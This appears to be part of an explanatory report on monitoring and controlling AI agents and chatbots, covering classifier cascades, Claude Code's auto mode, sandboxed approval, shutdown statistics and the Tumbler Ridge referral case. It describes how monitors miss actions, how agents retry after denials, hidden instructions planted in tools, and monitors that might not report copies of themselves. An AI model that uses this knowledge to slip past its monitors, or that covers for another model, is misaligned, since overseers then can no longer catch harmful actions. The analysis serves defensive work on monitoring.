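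The OpenAI researcher who had announced the monitoring replied that an agent would first have to work out how to evade it. Models at the time seemed unable to control what their written reasoning revealed, so the researcher expected the monitor to see an agent planning such an attempt. The researcher also called adversarial testing of the monitor a high priority. The argument about planning is weaker now because newer models are harder to monitor, as *astra is hard to monitor* argues. Even in March, it applied only to deliberate evasion, and the reply gave no estimate of how often the monitor missed an agent's ordinary, unplanned mistakes.

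By October OpenAI had moved to a layered system. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. The company now also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and tries to defeat its own monitors. Recorded incidents have the same weakness as employee reports, because someone had to notice them first.

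### Helping reviewers catch more

Training helps only a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual on handling them and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs, and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Nurses still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half of the alarms, so changing what reaches reviewers is probably more promising than asking them to try harder.

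Severity tiers protect the most urgent cases when the workload rises. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity alarm in 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the high-severity response by one second, while about five extra alarms an hour slowed the low-severity response by as much. Some of this difference may come from the equipment, because staff had to silence the most severe alarms by hand at the bedside, while the others stopped if the patient's vital signs returned to normal. The researchers also could not tell which alarms were true.

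Dividing flags into tiers delays review of any harmful sessions in the lower tier. If the company in the running example put the strict threshold's 140 flags in an urgent queue and the other 930 in a slower one, 30 of the 70 harmful sessions would be in the slower queue. Only about 3% of the flags there would be real, so reviewers would likely be least attentive to that queue.

Grouping related flags reduces the repetition that Ancker and colleagues found harmful. If ten steps in one agent session cross the threshold, a reviewer should receive one case with ten marked steps, not ten flags. A short delay can also remove alarms that resolve themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms from monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting just over 30 seconds before sounding would have prevented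 those alarms, but it would also have delayed every real one. A delay is riskier with an AI agent, because a single command can do permanent damage and leave nothing unusual to see afterward.

Some hospitals have tried software that learns which alerts each prescriber dismisses and stops showing them. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have found this approach feasible, along with tiered alerts and requiring a reason for overriding a serious alert. A feasible approach may still be unsafe. For example, software that learned from Claude Code users, who approve 97% of prompts, could stop showing almost all of them.

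A model can also summarize each case so that a reviewer doesn't have to read a session of several hundred steps. There is little direct evidence that this helps. Claude Code users are more willing to reject plans than single commands, which suggests that people judge a short account of a whole task better than a stream of commands, but that comparison was not designed to test summaries. The model may also leave out the step that matters, in which case even an attentive reviewer will miss it. A summary should therefore link each statement to the original record and show in full the steps that triggered the flag.

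An operator can test whether summaries or any other change helps by putting known harmful cases in the review queue and comparing how many of them reviewers catch with and without the change. Anthropic's swapped prompt was a test of this kind. A team that plants five cases every working day will have about 100 results after a month. If reviewers catch 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their recall on such cases is about 82% to 95%. That is precise enough to notice a fall to 50%, but each of 22 reviewers will have seen only four or five cases, far too few to judge anyone individually. Planting cases also means reviewers see apparent violations more often, which may keep them more alert. Staff have to remove the planted cases before anyone blocks a user because of them.

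Model triage can make a looser threshold useful again. Suppose a stronger model reads all 10,090 flags at the loose threshold, keeps 95% of the true ones and discards 90% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive about 1,085 flags, about 85 of them true, which is nearly the same workload as at the middle threshold. If reviewers again recognize 90% of the true flags, they catch 77 harmful sessions a day instead of 63. At $0.50 per flag, the model costs about $5,000 a day. If each catch prevents half of a $2,000 loss, the 14 extra catches save about $14,000 a day.

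The gain depends on the stronger model noticing what the first monitor noticed. When models watch other models, they may share blind spots, or a model may fail to report a copy of itself. OpenAI's researcher acknowledged the second concern in March and explained that several monitors, including older models, read each session. Operators also need to check what the triage model discards. In this example it discards about 9,000 flags a day, of which only four or five are real. Reviewers who sampled 100 of them daily would find a real one about once every three weeks. Planting known cases before the triage step would reveal a problem with triage much sooner.

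## Blocking actions in real time

A block has to happen before the money leaves or the command runs, while an audit can happen later. Stripe's monitor responds in under 100 milliseconds because a shopper is waiting. A coding agent can wait longer, but it may run hundreds of commands in a session, and a three-second check on each of 200 commands adds ten minutes. People can't review every action at that speed, so software has to block or allow each one without human review. It also has less evidence than an auditor, because the later payments or commands that might expose a fraud haven't happened yet.

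Every action needs a check, so the cost of checking matters too. In the running example, a model that costs three cents per session would add $30,000 a day, nearly half of the $65,000 that misses and false blocks cost at the middle threshold.

### How a cascade works

A cascade reduces this cost by using a cheap monitor to screen everything and a costlier one to examine only the suspicious cases. Suppose the company's existing monitor costs one cent per session and a stronger model costs three cents. The cascade then works as follows:

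1. The cheap monitor scores all 1,000,000 sessions, which costs $10,000.
2. Its threshold is very low, so it flags 98 of the 100 harmful sessions but also 10% of the harmless ones.
3. Sessions below the threshold continue. The other 100,000 or so go to the stronger model, which costs $3,000.
4. The stronger model blocks 80% of the harmful sessions it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 78 harmful sessions and 1,000 harmless ones.

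The cascade has about the same false positive rate as the middle threshold (0.1%) but catches 78 harmful sessions instead of 70. It costs $13,000, compared with $30,000 for running the stronger model on everything.

The first threshold can be this loose because a first flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. If the cheap monitor blocked everything it flagged, it would turn away 100,000 harmless sessions a day, at a cost of $500,000. Escalating a harmless session costs eight cents on average: three cents for the check and five cents for the 1% chance of a $5 false block. Escalating a harmful one prevents 80% of a $2,000 loss, or $1,600. It therefore pays to escalate any session whose probability of harm is above 0.08/1,600, or about 0.005%, compared with 0.25% for an outright block. Lowering the first threshold from the loose setting, which flags 1% of harmless sessions, adds about 90,000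 sessions, 8 of them harmful. That is about 0.009%, which is above the 0.005% needed, so the extra checks are worth their cost.

The stronger model never receives the two harmful sessions that the first monitor failed to flag. The recalls of the two stages multiply, as they do for a monitor and its human reviewers, so the combined recall here is 98% × 80%, or about 78%. If the first monitor had missed 30 of the 100 harmful sessions, even a perfect second stage could have caught only 70.

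### A cascade that screens chatbot conversations

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes cascades that stop a chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first version, both stages were language models, and the first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second.

The developers set the two thresholds on different data. They limited missed attacks by choosing a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of recorded attacks. They limited false positives by choosing a second-stage threshold at which that stage alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

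About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the first uses 0.33 units on every exchange and the second adds an average of 0.1, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the paper reports. The paper also reports that this cascade used 5.4 times less compute than an earlier system that ran one large classifier on every exchange. A more efficient second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction by itself, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat below the 2.3 that these rounded figures imply.

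The first stage used most of the computing power, so the developers replaced it with a probe, which reuses activations that the chatbot computes anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many. With the probe in place, the second stage accounts for nearly all the computation, and it receives only 5.5% of traffic. Total computation falls from 0.43 units to 0.055, an eightfold reduction that again matches the paper. The final system uses about 40 times less computing power than the single large classifier and about 29 times less than the older generation of classifiers.

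The probe runs while the chatbot is writing, so the system can stop an answer partway through. A single flag ends the reply, so the developers smooth the probe's score over neighbouring tokens to keep one odd word from ending a harmless answer. For an escalated exchange, the system averages the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's and 45% on the second classifier's. The average worked better than either score alone, probably because the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

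Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of shadow running on real traffic, compared with a published figure of 0.38% for its predecessor, which it calls an 87% drop in refusals. But the paper gives a rate of 0.073% for the version of the older system that it tested, which would make the drop about 32%. Two intermediate versions flagged even fewer queries than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, so the main gain from the last step was less computation. The probe escalated about 110 queries for each one that the final system flagged.

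Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to break the final system. They found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight test questions. One vulnerability is too few to show that this system is harder to break than the two-model cascade, in which testers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, but it doesn't check every action. According to Anthropic, fixed rules first allow tools that only read or search. They also allow edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

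The classifier uses one model in two stages. In stage one, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it answers yes, stage two gives it the same input but asks it to reason in writing before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so stage two can reuse most of the computation from stage one.

The classifier's input contains the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The developers leave out the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to approve something dangerous. They also leave out the output of tools, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a computing job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or guessed it.

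Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real ones) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage two cleared about 95% of stage one's false flags, but also about 11% of its correct flags on dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may also miss more of those.

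In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but counted weak evidence as user consent. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The developers tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording they tried made it worse overall.

These figures are for the version released in early 2026. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, partly in response to outside attack tests. It has also added "hard denies", a category of actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks for them. For some commands, the classifier now receives extra facts, such as whether code is going to a public or private destination.

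### Why an independent test found many more errors

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 administrative requests, such as deleting old files or restarting faulty services. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, a false positive rate of 19.8%.

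The test was deliberately difficult. Many requests were vague, and the items the agent was allowed to change had names very similar to those of items it had to leave alone. Anthropic's 10,000 harmless actions came from ordinary work, where most decisions are easier. But vague wording can't fully explain the misses, since auto mode missed 80.8% of unsafe actions even when the requests were most explicit.

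Part of the gap comes from edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. Fifty-one of them were unsafe, and each one counts as a miss. Without the edits, the miss rate is 70.3% and the false positive rate rises to 31.9%. Retries also inflated the false positives. When auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent tried again with one service at a time, and each block of a permitted restart counted as another false positive.

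Ji and colleagues also compared requests about test systems with requests about live ones. The miss rate was lower for live systems (74.7% versus 88.1%), but the false positive rate was higher (34.8% versus 9.2%). Blocking more readily makes sense where a mistake would do more harm, but here many extra false blocks brought only a modest gain in recall. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any check.

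Auto mode's error rates depend on the work the agent is doing, so neither pair is the "true" one. A company that lets agents manage live systems should measure the rates on its own tasks before relying on Anthropic's.

### Running a command before approving it

Some harmful commands look exactly like safe ones. A command to delete a project's temporary files runs whatever instructions the project contains, and these might delete the source code too. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks with a harmful instruction of this kind hidden in a tool. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

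In this test, auto mode, using an OpenAI model as its classifier, let 62.7% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. A stricter approver that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the twins. Changing the threshold could not solve this tradeoff, because the approver received nearly the same text for a dangerous task as for its safe twin.

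Wu and colleagues' system runs each command in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no network access, and gives the approver a short report of which files changed and what the command tried to send. The system keeps the result if the approver allows the command and restores the earlier state otherwise. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the system blocked 1 of the 102 twins. The extra evidence improved the approver's ROC curve. Asking a model to predict the command's effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

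A typical approval took 3.2 seconds, almost the same as without the report, and the sandbox added another half second to each allowed command. Model costs rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. The benefit was smaller on a second, more varied benchmark of 682 tasks, where 6.7% ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step.

The sandbox can't undo anything that leaves it, such as an email or a payment, so the system has to hold those back until it has a decision. A tool might also behave differently the next time it runs, and neither benchmark included an attacker who exploited this.

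In the same tests, undoing actions afterwards seemed to be a poor substitute for blocking them, and some actions, such as sending a password, can't be undone. One system let each command take effect, then showed the agent a summary of the changes so that it could reverse them. Harm remained in 35.3% of the tasks with hidden instructions, mostly because the agent didn't reverse the changes. On the second benchmark, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, slightly more than with no approval step.

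### How small error rates add up

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds low, but an agent may need approval for hundreds of actions in one session. If the rate is *f* and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in *n* harmless actions is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

For 200 actions at 0.4%, this is 1 − 0.996^200, or 55%.

| False positive rate per action | 20 actions | 200 actions | 1,000 actions |
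|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (auto mode's stage one alone) | 83% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.4% (both stages) | 8% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

To keep the chance of any false block below 5% over 200 actions, the classifier could wrongly block at most about 1 action in 3,900. Real errors probably cluster, because a classifier that wrongly blocks one action in a project will block similar actions too. Fewer sessions would then contain a false block than the table implies, but some would contain many.

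The same arithmetic makes some usage figures hard to interpret. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, if every session had 26 checked actions, all harmless, about 10% of sessions would still include a denial. Someone would have to read a sample of the denials to find out how many were right.

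### Returning a denial with a reason

A 200-action session would have 0.8 false blocks on average, so more than half of such sessions would fail if every false block ended the session. Auto mode instead returns the denial to the agent with a reason and tells it to find a safer way without working around the block. A false block then usually leads to one retry.

In one test by Wu and colleagues, a user asked an agent to update a database by running a particular command. The command would also have deleted three tables, so the approver blocked it and explained that the database would shrink and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the command that performed the update, so the user still got the result they had asked for.

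OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent approves or denies its requests to act outside the sandbox. After a denial, Codex must find a substantially safer method or stop and ask the user. OpenAI reports that, in internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In the remaining cases, a denial may interrupt the user or leave the task unfinished.

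Cheaper false blocks also justify a lower threshold. If a retry reduced the cost of a false block in the running example from $5 to 50 cents, the break-even probability would fall from 0.25% to 0.025%. But retries give a dangerous action more chances to pass. If a classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time. This is one reason both companies stop an agent after repeated denials.

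### Between allowing and blocking

A system can respond to a middling score with something milder than a block, the mildest being a warning. When a web page or file appears to contain instructions meant to hijack the agent, auto mode adds a warning to the text before the agent reads it. A false warning does little harm, but the agent may ignore a correct one.

Asking the user to confirm an action is stronger if the user reads the question. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt, so asking too often may provide little protection.

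Extra verification works best when honest people can pass it much more easily than attackers. In the earlier example, a shop loses $20 by declining a good customer and $95 by accepting a stolen card. If it can only accept or decline, it should decline when the probability of fraud exceeds 17%. Suppose it can also ask buyers to confirm their identity through their bank, and that 95% of genuine customers and 10% of thieves pass. Verification errors would cost the shop an average of $1 per genuine customer and $9.50 per thief, making verification the cheapest choice when the probability of fraud is between about 1.2% and 67%. The shop would check many more buyers than it would otherwise have declined, but turn away far fewer good customers.

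Delaying an action allows time for more evidence, such as another payment on a stolen card. A bank can sometimes hold a large transfer for a day, but a shop can't keep a customer waiting at the till. When a decision can wait seconds but not hours, the system can pass the case to a stronger model, as a cascade does.

*NEXUS*, a safety monitor for AI agents, combines four responses in one system. It examines an agent's plan before the agent carries out any of it. Nine fixed rules look for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions or access to sensitive data, and give each violation a severity. The monitor also searches the details of each step for passwords and suspicious addresses. A small statistical model then gives the whole plan a risk score from 0 to 1. The first matching row in this table determines the response:

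| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical violations | Block |
| One critical violation, score of 0.75 or more | Block |
| One critical violation, score below 0.75 | Ask the user to confirm |
| A high-severity violation | Ask the user to confirm |
| A medium-severity violation | Return the plan for revision |
| Nothing above low severity, score of 0.70 or more | Ask the user to confirm |
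| Anything else | Allow |

The 0.75 threshold sets how firm the response is when a rule has already found a violation, while the 0.70 threshold can stop a plan that the rules passed.

On 128 test plans, the fixed rules caught 94% of the unsafe ones, and changing the two thresholds barely changed that figure. The learned score alone caught 38%, but adding it to the rules raised the share of plans that received the correct response from 37% to 64%, by turning 35 requests for confirmation into blocks.

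Two facts weaken this evidence for fixed rules. First, when the developers retrained a model of the same type, with the same nine inputs, to give a safe-or-unsafe verdict, it also caught 94%. The 38% may therefore reflect a high threshold more than a limit of learned scores. Second, the developers wrote both the rules and the test-plan templates, so the plans may have suited the rules.

The full system did worse on 200 plans that the developers wrote without using the rules' vocabulary. It interrupted 16 of the 35 plans that it should have allowed, and it returned none of the 40 that needed revision. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose language model, chose the right response for 56% of these plans, compared with 44% for *NEXUS*. But GPT-4o took about 1.2 seconds per plan, while the rules and score together took about 0.2 milliseconds. The developers suggest using the fast monitor as a filter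 and a language model as the judge.

The monitor checked each turn separately, so it also missed all 95 test sessions in which the harm was apparent only from several turns together. After the developers gave it a record of earlier permissions, sensitive data and blocked attempts, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. The developers wrote these sessions themselves, so real ones would probably be harder.

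## Suspensions, shutdowns and reports to the police

A single flag is usually too weak to justify closing an account. In the running example of a million sessions a day, a shutdown was justified only above a 14% probability of harm, and a flag at the middle threshold means a probability of only 6.5%. Operators therefore tend to block or audit first and wait for more evidence before shutting anything down. A suspension, which is a shutdown that the operator may later lift, does less damage when it is wrong. A mistaken report to the police can do far more damage, and nobody can fully undo it.

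### What a second flag adds

The easiest way to combine evidence is to work in odds. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of harm by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in harmful cases than in harmless ones. At the middle threshold the monitor flags 70% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 700.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 accounts belongs to someone who misuses every session, and that the other accounts are harmless. The odds that a given account is misused start at 1 to 9,999. One flag multiplies those odds by 700, which raises the probability of misuse to 6.5%. If the monitor flags a second session and its errors on the two sessions are independent, the odds multiply by 700 again, to about 49 to 1. The probability of misuse is then 98%, which easily justifies a shutdown.

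But errors on the same account are rarely independent. A monitor that wrongly flags a security tester on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday, because the tester is doing the same work. If half of the harmless accounts with one flag get another in their next session, the second flag has a likelihood ratio of only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and the probability of misuse rises from 6.5% to 8.9%. Even if only 5% of them get another, the probability reaches about 50%, compared with 98% if the errors were independent.

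An operator can check whether a monitor's false flags on the same account are independent by taking accounts whose first flag turned out to be false and counting how often the monitor flags their next session. If the errors are independent, the monitor would flag about 1 in 1,000 of those sessions.

### Sequential tests

Counting flags alone is unfair to heavy users. An account with 1,000 harmless sessions has a 26% chance of at least two false flags, even if the errors are independent. A better rule also takes into account the sessions that raised no flag.

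The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War to inspect military supplies with fewer samples. After each session, the operator adds the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running total:

- a flag adds log(0.7/0.001), or 6.55
- a session without a flag adds log(0.3/0.999), or −1.20

The operator chooses α, the acceptable chance of shutting down a harmless account, and β, the acceptable chance of clearing a misused one. These set two bounds:

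upper bound = log((1 − β)/α)

lower bound = log(β/(1 − α))

With α at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10%, the bounds are about 6.8 and −2.3. The operator shuts the account down when the total reaches the upper bound, clears it when the total reaches the lower one, and otherwise keeps watching. A flag in the first session brings the total to 6.55, just short of a shutdown, and a second flag in the next session takes it to 13.1. If neither of the first two sessions is flagged, the total falls to −2.4 and the operator clears the account.

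When observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average. Wald's formulas for the bounds are approximate, and when evidence arrives in large steps, the test makes fewer errors than its targets allow. In this example, about 9% of misused accounts escape, but only about 1 harmless account in 90,000 loses access, compared with the 1 in 1,000 that the operator was willing to accept.

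That extra caution matters because the formulas leave out the base rate. If the test actually shut down 1 in 1,000 harmless accounts, about eleven of every twelve shutdowns would be wrong. An operator who wants to shut down only accounts with at least a 14% probability of misuse should set the upper bound at log(9,999 × 0.14/0.86), or about 7.4.

Clearing an account for good makes sense for a crate of shells but not for an account that a thief may take over next month. Letting the total run on doesn't solve the problem. After 700 sessions without a flag it would stand at about −842, and a thief could raise more than 100 flags before it recovered. The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

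new total = max(0, old total + log likelihood ratio)

With an upper bound of 6.8, the test becomes a rule simple enough to apply by hand, which shuts an account down if a second flag arrives within six sessions of the first. If every session by the thief is harmful, the rule stops the account after about three sessions. Across the million daily sessions, it would also shut down about six innocent accounts a day, assuming errors are independent. Because the test has no fixed end, its false alarms are measured as a rate over time rather than as a single overall probability.

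Both tests require a guess about what misuse looks like. If an abuser behaves well in nine sessions out of ten, a session without a flag is very weak evidence of innocence and should lower the total by only 0.07. A flag then adds 4.26, and two flags up to 24 sessions apart are enough for a shutdown. This version is better at catching occasional abusers but shuts down about 24 innocent accounts a day.

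### Counting rules in practice

Many operators use a simple count instead. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier approves or denies an agent's commands. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, the system ends the process.

At the classifier's published false positive rate of 0.4%, and with independent errors, three false denials in a row would stop only about 1 in 80,000 harmless sessions of 200 actions. But an agent often responds to a denial by trying something similar. If each retry had a 50% chance of another false denial, the same limit would stop 18% of those sessions. The limit of 20 does not depend on a session's length. A harmless session with 5,000 checked actions would collect about 20 false denials, so roughly half of such sessions would reach the limit.

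The same count also leads to different outcomes depending on whether a user is present. A user can read the denials and let the agent continue, while ending an unattended process may waste hours of work. That is a reason to set a higher limit for unattended processes, but the lack of anyone to notice damage is a reason not to.

Apple chose a much higher count in 2021, when it planned to compare photos uploaded to iCloud with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Its staff could have reviewed an account's matching photos only after about 30 matches. Apple assumed that one harmless photo in a million would match, and it aimed to wrongly identify at most one account in a trillion per year. If errors were independent, eight matches would meet that target for a library of 100,000 photos. Requiring 30 allowed for larger libraries and for errors that occur together, such as false matches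 on a burst of nearly identical pictures, but it also meant that staff would not have reviewed an account with 29 matching images.

Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Critics had argued that governments could demand searches for other kinds of images, and requiring more matches would not have addressed that objection.

### Voting between monitors

Chemical plants and power stations face a similar choice when a sensor reading calls for an emergency shutdown. A false trip can stop production for days, and a missed one can end in an explosion. Many plants therefore install three sensors, or channels, and shut down when any two of them call for it. If each channel makes an error with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

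3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of a spurious trip and a 5% chance of missing a real emergency.

| Votes needed | Spurious trips | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Of the three voting rules, only two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error. But the gain disappears if one cause makes all the channels fail together, for instance because a technician calibrated them against the same faulty gauge. If a tenth of each channel's errors come from such common causes, spurious trips rise from 0.03% to about 0.12% and misses from 0.7% to about 1.1%. Adding identical channels cannot reduce these rates below 0.1% and 0.5%. Engineers therefore prefer to combine different kinds of sensor, such as pressure and temperature sensors.

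AI monitors have the same problem. Suppose three monitors, each with the error rates of the middle threshold, read every session in the running example, and the company shuts down any session that at least two of them flag. If their errors were independent, the company would stop 78 of the 100 harmful sessions and only three harmless ones a day, a precision of 96%. If all three monitors shared a tenth of their false flags, it would stop about 102 harmless sessions a day, and precision would fall to about 43%.

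Monitors built on similar models probably share many more errors than that, because they learned from much the same text and often receive the same instructions. Three copies of one model with slightly different prompts may be little better than one. Monitors that use different evidence should do better together, as the probe and the classifier did in Anthropic's cascade for screening chatbot conversations.

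Before a company relies on a vote among monitors, it can test whether their errors are independent. It takes 1,000 false flags from one monitor and counts how many a second monitor also raises. Independent errors would produce about one shared flag if the second monitor wrongly flags about 1 in 1,000 harmless cases. If the count is 300, agreement between the two monitors is weak evidence.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

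In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account for breaking its usage policy after an automated system flagged it for human review. The company did not report the user to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence.

Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that the 18-year-old user killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. According to police, those killed were the shooter's mother and stepbrother, an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13.

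When the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. A person whose account is shut down may come back under another name. The shutdown may also deprive the operator of its best source of further evidence, since a new account starts with no history of flags.

The automated monitor had flagged the account, but the decision whether to report it to the police depended on a second, higher threshold that people applied to the same evidence. OpenAI has since lowered that threshold. O'Leary wrote that the company had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts and made the criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral, its term for a report to the police. O'Leary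 wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if the company discovered it today.

That statement is hard to assess because everyone now knows what the user went on to do. A fairer test would apply the new criteria to all the accounts OpenAI banned for violence in 2025 and count how many others it would have referred. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, which came 16 days after the attack, so the work predated the attack. If the new criteria were also in force before the attack, rechecking closed cases might have brought this one to the police in time.

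British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, the lawsuit alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them. The lawsuit attributes this allegation to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has ruled on it. If the allegation is true, who had the authority to apply the written criteria matters more than the criteria themselves.

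Outsiders can't yet judge whether the original decision was reasonable. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The provincial privacy commissioner has also ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI is contesting the order in court (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

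### How low to set the bar for a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several stages between a flag and a report to the police. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation together with the user's other relevant behaviour, because messages that look harmless one at a time can form a worrying pattern. The reviewers dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

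The argument for a low bar follows from weighing the harm of missed attacks against the harm of needless reports. If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless report, and the police can prevent one in ten of the attacks they hear about, a report is worthwhile once the probability of an attack reaches about 0.1%, a risk few people would call "credible and imminent".

The argument against it starts from how rare attackers are. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning an attack. A process that reports 90% of the planners and only 1 in 100,000 of the other users would report 45 planners and about 5,000 innocent people, so just under 1% of its reports would be right. Under the cost rule, that is still accurate enough to justify reporting, so the disagreement is about whether the rule's inputs are believable.

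There are good reasons to doubt them. Police who receive more than 100 false reports for each real one may start to dismiss them all, as hospital staff do with alarms, and would then prevent fewer attacks. A false report can also do much more damage than an awkward visit. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and ordered to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved a child's life or led to a man being jailed over things he would never have done.

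Privacy is even harder to include in the rule, because losing it also harms people who are never reported. Someone with violent thoughts may stop telling a chatbot about them, when the chatbot might have calmed the person down or directed them to help. A company that counts only wrongly reported users will miss this harm.

Milder responses could make the decision somewhat easier. OpenAI's reviewers can have a teenager's parents notified if they see signs of acute distress, and in April the company was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. Both measures are mainly for users who may harm themselves. A relative who hears about a threat to others might be able to intervene, but might also be the target. Two of the victims in Tumbler Ridge were relatives of the attacker.

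OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company didn't give the number of users or conversations behind that figure, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. Without such numbers, the count fits almost any level of performance. Here are two invented possibilities:

| Users planning violence | Correct referrals out of 200 | Precision | Recall |
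|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 180 | 90% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 10% | 0.4% |

In the first case, the bar is about right or a little high. In the second, OpenAI misses nearly everyone it is looking for and mostly reports innocent people, so it needs a better monitor more than a different bar. A rise in referrals next quarter would be just as hard to interpret, since it could come from a lower bar, more users or more violence.

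The Brazilian case, one of two that OpenAI cited to support its claim, doesn't help to interpret the figure because the police must have arrested the man before the quarter began. He left custody on August 13 after 54 days, which puts the arrest around June 20.

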